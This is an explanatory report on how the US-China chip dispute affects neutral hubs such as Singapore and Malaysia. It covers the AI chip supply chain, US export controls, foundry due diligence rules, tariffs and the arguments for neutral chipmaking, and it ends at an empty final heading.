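# Neutral countries in the US-China chip dispute: chip factories and the supply of AI compute

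## How an AI chip is made, and which countries stand between the United States and China

The United States restricts which advanced computer chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies may buy. China has responded with its own export controls and a drive to depend less on foreign suppliers. Several other countries, most importantly Singapore and Malaysia, trade with both, and some host chip factories or large data centres. Since 19 November 2026, US law has required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the new rule by the law firm Holland & Knight.

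Governments and analysts disagree about what neutral countries contribute. These countries may increase the supply of AI compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models, and may also give China a way around the US rules. Both effects depend largely on which steps in making and using an AI chip happen there.

### One chip, from design to data centre

One example of an AI chip is the Rubin GPU, the newest accelerator from the Californian company Nvidia. An accelerator is the processor that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. On 31 May 2026, Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin, the family of server racks built around this chip, was ramping up to full production and would begin shipping in the autumn (NVIDIA, 2026).

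**Design.** Nvidia owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out the chip's billions of transistors with specialised design software, most of which is sold by three companies. The American firms Synopsys and Cadence held 31% and 30% of the market in 2024, and Germany's Siemens held 13%, according to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. American companies are strongest in design, which helps explain why they took 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025 (Opportimes, 2026). That figure counts sales by the seller's nationality, and many of the chips were made in Asia.

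**Chipmaking tools.** Chip factories, called fabs, build each chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, then clean and inspect the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that produce it. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with revenue of $27.5 billion that year, ahead of the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Those four companies' machines mostly handle steps other than printing. The industry association SEMI (2026) put worldwide tool sales in 2025 at $135.1 billion.

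**The leading-edge fab.** Nvidia sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For Rubin that is TSMC of Taiwan, which uses its 3-nanometre process (Lapedus, *Foundryecosystem Report*). The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication at the most advanced processes. TSMC took a record 72.5% of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), while South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts the share for Taiwan as a whole at over 78%. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in promoting its importance, but the figure roughly matches the combined share of TSMC and the smaller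 Taiwanese foundries.

**High-bandwidth memory.** An accelerator's speed is limited by how quickly data reaches it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, and each Rubin carries eight stacks. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

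Those shares change quickly. In January, Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) cited industry sources who said SK hynix had a commanding lead in memory for Rubin, the industry's flagship product. SK hynix's share of all HBM revenue was 58% in the first quarter. Lapedus quotes a later assessment that Rubin was delayed by trouble qualifying the new memory, mainly at SK hynix and to a lesser extent at Micron.

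**Advanced packaging.** TSMC joins the finished processor and its memory into one working unit by setting them side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring. It calls this method CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, which grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC is aiming for 140,000 by the end of 2026, and Nvidia has secured roughly half of that year's output, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*.

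**Testing.** Specialist firms check the chips for faults. For Rubin, Taiwanese firms do most of this work too. NVIDIA lists the packaging and testing companies SPIL and KYEC among its main chip partners. *Rubin testing supply chain takes shape*, by Wang and Chen, describes Taiwanese firms investing heavily in extra testing capacity.

**Server assembly.** Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then build the chips into servers and racks. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are the best known. Dell, HPE and Supermicro of the United States and Lenovo of China also sell systems. NVIDIA counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the Vera Rubin supply chain. That count covers everything in the rack, and the processors and memory come from far fewer places.

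**Installation.** Finally, a cloud company or an AI developer installs the racks in a data centre. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave are among the companies adopting parts of the platform. This step is the least tied to any one place. A data centre needs land, electricity, cooling and permission to receive the chips, and many countries that could not build a leading-edge fab can provide the first three.

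Some steps are much scarcer than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic output, the processor part of the chip. Phones, laptops and networking gear took most of the rest of the logic output. A designer short of processor wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker for them, but one short of HBM had to wait for new capacity because there were few other buyers to outbid. Packaging was the scarcest step in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory became the scarcest. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and processor wafers to become scarcer too, because chips such as Rubin are moving to the 3-nanometre process.

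The steps that limit AI chip production take place mostly in Taiwan and South Korea. To increase the world's supply of accelerators, a country has to add capacity at one of those steps or supply something they depend on.

### Why a fab takes years, and why older chips are a different business

Demand for AI chips has been obvious since 2023, but other countries have not simply built more fabs, partly because of the money required. A fab is a very large clean room filled with machines from the few suppliers listed above, and those suppliers have other orders to fill. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, and even for the EUV machines to go in them.

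Fabs also take years to build and bring into production. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. After the building is finished and the tools are installed, engineers spend months tuning the process until enough of the chips on each wafer work. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) points out that fabs cannot run at scale without a steady supply of people with specialised skills and clean-room experience. Converge Digest reports that companies have announced over $500 billion of American chip projects since 2020, and that the US industry expects them to triple the country's capacity by 2032.

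Flash memory, which stores data in phones and servers, shows how little higher prices can increase chip supply in the short run. Industry revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about five times that of a year earlier, but most of the new capacity is forecast to arrive in 2029 or later, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*. A government courting a fab today therefore has to judge what the market will be like in the early 2030s.

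The type of chip a fab makes matters as much as its opening date. Leading-edge chips come from the newest and densest processes, such as the 3-nanometre process used for Rubin. Mature chips come from older processes, usually 28 nanometres and above. These numbers once described a physical dimension but are now closer to generation names. Mature chips manage power, read sensors and run radios in cars, Wi-Fi routers, home appliances and industrial robots. Their buyers care about reliability and price, so a process that has run for fifteen years has an advantage because its faults are known and its machines are paid for.

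Revenue from leading-edge chips has been growing much faster than revenue from mature ones. TSMC's revenue rose 36.1% in 2025, to $122.5 billion, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). UMC of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries of the United States, which depend largely on mature and specialised chips, grew by 5.5% and 0.6%, to about $7 billion each. China's three largest foundries have added a great deal of mature capacity, but their combined share of world foundry revenue fell from about 9.7% in 2022 to 8.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). Revenue share understates their output, since a mature wafer sells for far less than a leading-edge one, and they may well be making a growing share of the world's chips by number.

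AI servers also need mature chips for power management, and Evertiq notes that orders for these have kept older fabs busy. A shortage of mature chips could therefore delay a server. But making more mature chips does not increase the supply of accelerators, and a mature fab cannot switch to making accelerators because it lacks the tools and the process. This matters for Singapore, where UMC and GlobalFoundries both run such fabs.

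### What an export control is

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before anyone sends a listed item to certain countries, buyers or uses. US controls also cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It introduced sweeping limits on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, partly to catch chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just under the thresholds, according to the news digest HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The US government says it is concerned that computing power built on American technology will strengthen foreign militaries and threaten US security. Chips are well suited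 to export controls because large AI models need many of them and few companies make them. The controls also cover chipmaking tools, because a limit on chips alone would become less effective once China could make its own. The government does grant some licences, and between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies.

### Three tests for a neutral hub

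Plenty of governments say that they do not take sides in the dispute. The claim means more for some than for others, and a country counts as a neutral hub if it passes three tests:

1. It trades with both the United States and China in chips, tools or computing services.
2. It has not chosen to ban either side from that trade.
3. It has real capacity of its own, in chip factories or in data centres.

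The second is harder to apply, because a country may shut out Chinese buyers without having decided to. A country fails the test if it adopts a restriction as its own policy and aims it at one of the two sides. Malaysia does not fail when a data centre there turns away a Chinese customer to keep its supply of Nvidia chips, because the data centre is obeying an American rule. A law against smuggling or false declarations does not fail either, because it is not a ban on China.

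**Singapore** makes about one in ten of the world's chips, specialising in mature ones, and around a fifth of its chipmaking equipment, according to CNA's *Why Singapore remains a key player in the global semiconductor race*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there, as HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports. Most of the rest went straight to other countries, so sales billed to Singapore are a poor measure of its own computing capacity.

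**Malaysia** also passes, though with more strain. It handles about 13% of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging, and American, European and Chinese chip firms work almost side by side in Penang, according to Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and the Chip Wars*. Data centres are now the larger draw. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion, more than a third, of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

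In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin (*Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports*, Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025). The rule does not ban these exports, and it applies to a type of chip without mentioning China. More recently the government has promised to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve companies on the US blacklist. That goes further towards enforcing American policy, but it is still not a Malaysian decision to exclude China.

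**Vietnam** trades heavily with both the United States and China and has banned neither. It has attracted packaging plants and research centres, but its capacity is limited, and it is better thought of as a candidate for chipmaking than as an established chipmaker. In 2024, Fulcrum described power shortages that had forced factories to stop for hours a day, and a shortfall of engineers that could reach the tens of thousands by 2030.

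**India** is a doubtful case for two reasons. First, it has chosen on its own to restrict Chinese investment and apps. In April 2020 it began requiring government approval for investment from countries on its land borders, including China. At the end of June, after a border clash with Chinese troops, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Second, its chip industry is young. Tung lists ten approved and four deferred projects under the national semiconductor programme.

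**The United Arab Emirates** does business with both powers but is included here only for its data centres, since it has no significant chip fabs. The November 2026 rule treats it separately, requiring a licence except for deals that involve only preapproved companies. If Washington in effect chooses who may run a country's largest data centres, that country is more neutral in its foreign policy than in its AI compute.

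### Why Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany do not count

All four of these third countries sell a great deal to China, and three of them have also chosen restrictions of their own. Japan put 23 types of chipmaking tool under export control in 2023. Taiwan added Huawei, China's leading technology company, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, to its list of restricted buyers in 2025. Germany blocked the sale of a chip factory in Dortmund to a Chinese-owned buyer in 2022. Japan and Germany are treaty allies of the United States, and Taiwan relies on American arms against a Chinese government that claims the island as its territory.

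American law sorts countries in much the same way. Under the new rule, as Holland & Knight explain, a company that designs advanced chips can qualify as "authorized" only if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of favoured countries. Factories that make chips for an authorized company are exempt from a licence requirement. The favoured groups include Germany, Japan, South Korea and India, but not Singapore or Malaysia. India's inclusion is one more reason to hesitate over calling it neutral.

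South Korea is the hardest of the four to classify. It is a treaty ally that hosts American troops, but it has been slower than Japan to write its own restrictions, and Samsung and SK hynix both run large memory fabs in China. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US controls ended that trade. South Korea would pass all three tests on commerce alone, but it is left off the list because it is a US ally and does not claim to stand between the two powers as Singapore and Malaysia do.

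## How US export rules and tariffs reach chip factories in third countries

Singapore and Malaysia have not banned Chinese customers, but chip factories in both countries are still subject to US export controls, which limit the customers they can serve. A fab in Penang may need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it can deliver an order, even if it has no American owners and ships nothing to the United States. US tariffs have mattered less so far because they apply only to chips that enter the United States, and the US government has exempted most of those.

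### The controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS released its first broad package of chip export controls. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* describes new categories of controlled chips and tools, and limits on supplying supercomputers and advanced fabs in China. The package also barred Americans, wherever they live, from supporting those fabs, and extended US control over goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

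A year later, BIS widened the licence requirements to 43 countries because it believed Chinese buyers were using some of them as transit points, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also began to judge chips by performance density (computing power relative to the chip's area) instead of how fast they exchange data with other chips.

In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and many more chipmaking tools. At the same time it added 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that suppliers may not serve without a licence. Most were Chinese, but Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* notes that some were Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean.

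The Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025, days before it left office. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The second concerned foundries, and the Trump administration has kept it and made it stricter.

BIS also loosened some controls in January 2026, when it began reviewing licence applications for certain Nvidia and AMD chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. US rules calculate TPP by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation.

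The relaxation does not help hubs in neutral countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still presumes refusal for chips re-exported to China from a third country. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the same presumption applies to a company outside China that has a Chinese parent. A distributor in Singapore therefore has little chance of a licence to send these chips to Shanghai from its own warehouse, and in practice a legal shipment has to start in the United States.

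The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It imposes the licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, limits how much AI compute foreign data centres may provide to Chinese companies, and changes what foundries must do before they ship an advanced chip.

### Five questions for a fab in Penang or Singapore

**Is the item American?** A machine made in the United States stays under US jurisdiction wherever it goes. If a fab in Penang sells a used American etching machine to a Chinese company also in Penang, US law treats the sale as a transfer within a foreign country, and the fab has to check whether it needs a licence. That depends on what the machine is, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Even when US rules apply, a sale may not need a licence. For example, most mature chips can go to an ordinary Chinese buyer without one.

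A product made in Malaysia normally stays outside US control if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. This threshold matters more to companies that assemble servers or tools than to fabs, since a finished chip has few separate parts. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a company can no longer rely on the threshold if it knows that the AI chips in a server will be used in a data centre in a way that the November rule restricts.

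Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States controls some goods made entirely abroad, with no American parts, because they were made with American technology, software or machinery. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that the production equipment need only have been designed in the United States. Almost every fab in the world uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so a company cannot escape the rule by building in Singapore instead of Texas.

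The rule has several versions, each with limits. The version for advanced computing applies only to items that fall within both a product scope and a destination scope, according to the regulatory text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *AI Diffusion Rule*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS has kept the destination scope worldwide, so whether the rule covers an AI chip depends mainly on the product scope.

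BIS puts a chip in its most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, if the chip has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has a TPP of 15,832. A power-management chip from a mature fab in Singapore does almost no arithmetic, so it falls far below both thresholds.

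The version for chipmaking tools is broader. Since December 2024 it has covered listed types of foreign-made tools bound for China if they contain even one American chip. BIS tells exporters to presume that every chipmaking tool contains one. Japan and the Netherlands won exemptions because they run similar controls, but Singapore and Malaysia did not. A toolmaker that wants to sell to China under only its own government's rules therefore has a reason to build in Japan rather than Malaysia.

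Some versions of the foreign direct product rule apply to named companies and cover a much wider range of goods than the other versions. A fab in Singapore that uses American tools can sell a 28-nanometre Wi-Fi chip to an ordinary Chinese appliance maker without a US licence, but it needs one to sell the same chip to Huawei. Fabs that make older kinds of chips are therefore more likely to be affected by the controls because of who their customers are than because of what they make.

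A chip factory's customer on the US Entity List may also be in a neighbouring country. BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list from 23 November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

Since 17 November 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to supply AI chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, even if the company operates in Kuala Lumpur. BIS restated this rule on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

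For other goods, the restrictions on a listed company do not currently apply to a subsidiary unless BIS has listed it by name too. The affiliates rule, which BIS published in September 2025, would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%.

National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of a third. Their combined stake reaches the 50% threshold, so the third company would face the same restrictions as its owners. If the smaller stake were 19%, the rule would not automatically apply, even if the two owners controlled the board. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

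The affiliates rule is not in force. The United States suspended it in November 2025 in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earths, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The suspension was initially for a year. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without changing or repealing the rule, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports.

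Two more months make little difference to a company planning a factory that will run for decades. If the rule returns, a packaging plant in Penang that is half-owned by listed Chinese companies could lose access to American tools and spare parts, even if BIS never lists the plant itself. Companies therefore have a reason to keep listed Chinese investors below 50%, or out altogether, although Malaysia welcomes them.

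### An unfamiliar designer orders a 7-nanometre chip

A foundry may not know where the chips it makes end up. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chip matched the one in the processor. Reuters could not establish how the chip had reached Huawei (*U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China of Chips*, 2024).

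The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first responded with a letter to TSMC covering chips of 7 nanometres or below for AI accelerators and graphics processors bound for China. BIS can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company without first writing a general rule, which takes longer. In January 2025 it followed with a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the foundry due diligence rule.

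The rule puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A foundry that makes a logic chip at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below must presume that the chip belongs to class 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. The same presumption applies to outside companies that package and test such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) clarified in a correction the following month that, unless the presumption is rebutted, the chip needs a licence for every destination.

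The 2025 rule gave the manufacturer three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The designer could be "approved", meaning that BIS had put it on a published list, or "authorized", a provisional status for designers from favoured countries.
2. The foundry could package the chip itself, outside China, and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A chip without HBM could qualify under a higher limit in later years.
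3. An outside packaging company that BIS had approved could make the same attestation.

Suppose a young company in Singapore asks a Taiwanese foundry to make a 7-nanometre chip that processes camera images in cars. The chip performs 100 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 100 × 8 = 800, half of the lower threshold. It has 8 billion transistors and no HBM. Its performance does not make it a controlled AI chip, but the foundry must still presume that it is one because it is made on a 7-nanometre process.

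Before 19 November 2026, the foundry could easily resolve this by packaging the chip in Taiwan and confirming that its 8 billion transistors were below the 30 billion limit. It could then ship the chip. The new rule removes both attestation routes for designers in China, in other countries that BIS already treated with caution, and in the five newly controlled countries, which include Singapore and Malaysia, so a low transistor count no longer helps them.

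The Singaporean company now has to become approved or authorized. It cannot be authorized, because Singapore is not among the favoured countries, but it can apply to BIS for approval. Until BIS grants approval, the foundry needs a licence to ship the chip, even to a carmaker in Germany.

BIS looks separately at where a chip designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singaporean company could not qualify for authorization by opening a subsidiary in Munich. A German-owned designer in Munich with the same chip could be authorized.

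Authorized status is also temporary. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, once an initial period ends, a designer keeps the status for only 180 days after applying for approval, and must give the foundry information about its customers to pass on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The initial period was due to end on 13 April 2026, but BIS (2026) extended it to 31 December.

BIS had a reason to close the attestation routes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists three ways a Chinese company could obtain advanced computing power it was not allowed to buy: rent it abroad, have chips diverted through a third country, or design its own chips and order them from a foreign foundry. Some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, according to a source in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*.

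The same report says TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence. Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips if the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking customers' parent companies, large shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through companies in South-east Asia.

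TSMC has reportedly also held shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it checks them under the rule. An anonymous source quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) said that the rule affects processors for smartphones and self-driving cars, and could delay start-ups in many Asian countries. TSMC has not confirmed the holds, but the complaint is consistent with the text of the rule, which depends more on the manufacturing process and the designer's nationality than on what the chip can do.

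As a result, Singapore's chip designers now have a harder time ordering advanced chips than competitors in Germany or Taiwan, and an ambitious founder has a reason to set up the parent company elsewhere. But Singapore's fabs make mature chips that fall outside the presumption, and some Chinese designers who can no longer use TSMC's advanced processes may bring them simpler work. Those designers are unlikely to bring the same AI chips, because a design that needs 7 nanometres would be far larger and use far more power at 28.

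### Why designers in Israel are affected

Although Israel is a close American partner with a large chip design industry, the foundry rule affects it because of how BIS groups countries. BIS created many of these groups for older purposes, and Israel has long been in group D:4, which concerns missile technology. The November rule removes the attestation routes for designers from countries in that group.

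Israel is also outside A:1 and A:5, the two country groups whose companies can be authorized. An Israeli designer therefore loses one way to overcome the presumption and cannot use the other. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli companies that BIS has not already approved. Nvidia has thousands of engineers in Israel, but it is an American company on the approved list, so its designs should be unaffected.

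For now, a chip designer's access to advanced foundries depends partly on a classification that has little to do with AI. Nothing suggests that BIS meant to single out Israeli start-ups. It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Foreign-owned fabs inside China

The October 2022 controls could have stopped American tools from reaching Samsung's and SK hynix's memory fabs in China and TSMC's logic fab in Nanjing. BIS instead gave the three companies temporary permission to keep receiving the tools. It later made this permission open-ended through the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, which let a factory receive approved equipment without a separate licence for each shipment.

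BIS withdrew that status in 2025, effective 31 December. The first announcement covered the Chinese operations of Samsung and SK hynix, including a plant that SK hynix had bought from Intel, although PolicyRisk describes them as three "Chinese chipmakers". TSMC's Nanjing fab lost its status soon afterwards. The general VEU programme still exists but no longer covers these factories.

The factories are still open, and the US government gave all three companies annual licences to bring in American tools during 2026. Annual approval makes investment riskier than open-ended permission does, because a fab needs spare parts and maintenance for as long as it runs. When BIS withdrew the status, it also said that it would license companies to run existing fabs but did not intend to license expansion or better technology.

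Samsung and SK hynix can therefore keep using their existing factories in China, but they have a strong reason to put new production elsewhere. Neutral hubs benefit only if they can compete for that production. The two companies may prefer to expand at home in South Korea, where they already have engineers and suppliers, or in the United States, where the government is pressing them to build.

### Tariffs that mostly spare chips

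US tariffs affect a chip factory in Singapore only through customers who bring its chips into the United States. The main threat to those customers is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The Commerce Department opened a Section 232 investigation into semiconductors and chipmaking tools in 2025.

On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Chips for data centres in the United States are exempt, as are chips for certain other uses, such as research and repairs. These exemptions cover most of the chips that American companies import for their own use.

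The relaxed export policy that BIS published at almost the same time helps explain the duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. BIS requires independent testing in the United States before Nvidia can sell one to a Chinese customer, so the chip enters the country, incurs the 25% duty and then leaves for China. In practice the US government takes a share of the sale, and the duty gives chipmakers little reason to move a factory.

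A broader tariff could influence where companies choose to build. The January proclamation called for a review of the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026, after which the president could change the tariff. The government has not published the review. It proposed new tariffs on other goods in November 2026, but these exclude chips too. Companies therefore have to choose sites without knowing whether the exemption for most chips will last.

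Taiwan has negotiated some protection from US tariffs. Under terms announced in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building chip capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and 1.5 times once the factory is finished. For example, a company building a factory for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 a month afterwards.

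The allowance saves companies little while most chips enter the US duty-free, but it would save them a lot if Washington imposed a general chip tariff. A Taiwanese company earns it by building in Arizona but gets nothing comparable for building in Singapore. TSMC had already committed to Arizona in 2020, so the terms do not explain its first fab there, but they give it more reason to build others.

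Chinese customs rules can favour a chip factory outside the United States. Since April 2025, China has treated a chip as coming from the place where its wafer was processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's new semiconductor rule spares Taiwan fabs*. US customs uses the last place where the product changed substantially, which can be the packaging plant. A chip made in New York and packaged in Penang could therefore count as Malaysian when it enters the United States and American when it enters China.

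GlobalFoundries has fabs in New York and Singapore. When China raised its duty on American goods to 125% in April 2025, chips from the New York fab became far more expensive for Chinese buyers, while the duty did not apply to those from Singapore. The two governments cut their tariffs a month later, but a company that sells mature chips to China still has reason to prefer making them in Singapore in case the duties return.

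## The case for neutral hubs as larger and safer sources of chips

At a chip industry conference in Kuala Lumpur in May 2024, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, offered his country as "the most neutral and non-aligned location for semiconductor production". He presented this as a way to make the world's chip supply more secure, according to Lim (2024) in *Malaysia’s prime minister touts the country as a ‘neutral and non-aligned’ home*.

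The case for neutral hubs includes several claims. Chip buyers want a source outside both China and Taiwan, and a factory in a neutral country can sell to everyone. Extra sites make the supply less fragile, extra capacity eases shortages, and the host country gains skills and jobs. Some of these claims could be true without the others, since a fab could bring good jobs to Penang without improving the world's supply of AI chips.

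Singapore's government puts more stress on trust. The day after Washington announced the November 2026 licence rule, two ministries called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said they were seeking "trusted access" to chips for its companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. American chip companies want to keep selling AI chips to these countries, and they argue that refusing would help China.

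### Customers who want another source

Chipmakers say their customers are asking for this. In June 2024 NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, and Vanguard, a Taiwanese one backed by TSMC, announced a joint fab in Singapore for mature power-management chips, with production due in 2027. *Singapore carves out a space in the chip supply chain* (Lim, 2024) quotes NXP's chief executive, Kurt Sievers, as saying that the trend to "geographically diversify is very strong".

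Malaysia's chip industry association credits a strategy called China Plus One, in which a company keeps production in China and adds a site in another country. Collins Chong Yew Keat, an analyst at the University of Malaya, told BenarNews that Chinese firms do the same to avoid the effects of US sanctions (*Malaysia to invest $5.3B to become ‘neutral’ semiconductor hub amid US-China tensions*, 2024). He also said worries about Taiwan's security had increased interest in Malaysia.

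But a customer who wants a second location does not necessarily want a neutral one. A carmaker worried about Taiwan could buy from a fab in Germany, Japan or the United States. GlobalFoundries and UMC both explained their expansions in Singapore by its stable government and existing chip industry, which a country could have without being neutral. Supporters usually answer that neutrality is one attraction among several. Samuel Tan, a Malaysian property consultant, lists it alongside skilled workers, sound laws and a cheap currency. That is reasonable, but it makes the effect of neutrality hard to isolate. Where companies build is also better evidence than what their executives say, since Sievers was defending an investment his company had just made.

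### Selling to both sides

A neutral country can offer chipmakers access to customers in both blocs, which an American ally may not be able to do. This advantage is real for mature chips. Chips from GlobalFoundries' fab in Singapore avoided the duty that China put on American-made chips in 2025, and most ordinary Chinese companies can buy them without a US licence.

A neutral hub cannot sell to everyone, because a fab in Penang that uses American machines still needs a US licence to supply Huawei. Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knows how data centres there use their advanced chips and can help US authorities check, according to HeadTopics. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that some analysts think closer oversight could improve the region's standing with AI investors. In this version of the argument, a hub can sell to any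 customer US rules allow. That is a large market on both sides of the dispute for mature chips, but it excludes most of China for AI accelerators.

### When another factory makes supply safer

Anwar and his supporters also say that spreading production across more countries makes chip supply more resilient, but that depends on what the new factory is for.

Suppose each factory has a 5% chance each year of a long stoppage, perhaps from an earthquake or a blockade. If two factories can each make enough of the same chip, and their risks are unrelated, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second factory instead packages the chips that the first one makes, a stoppage at either interrupts supply, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

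A fab in Singapore makes supply safer if it can replace the output of one in Taiwan. A packaging plant does so only if plants elsewhere can do the same work. If it is the only plant that can package a particular chip, it becomes a new point of failure.

In practice, the risks are also related. UMC and Vanguard have their headquarters in Taiwan, so a blockade of the island could disrupt their fabs in Singapore. Nearly all fabs rely on the same few toolmakers. A supporter can reply that partial independence is still worth having, since a fab with its own staff and a stock of spare parts might keep running for months after losing contact with its head office. This is a good argument for mature chips, which cars and appliances need in large numbers. It is much weaker for AI accelerators, because no fab in Singapore or Malaysia could replace TSMC's 3-nanometre production.

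### The "Switzerland of chips"

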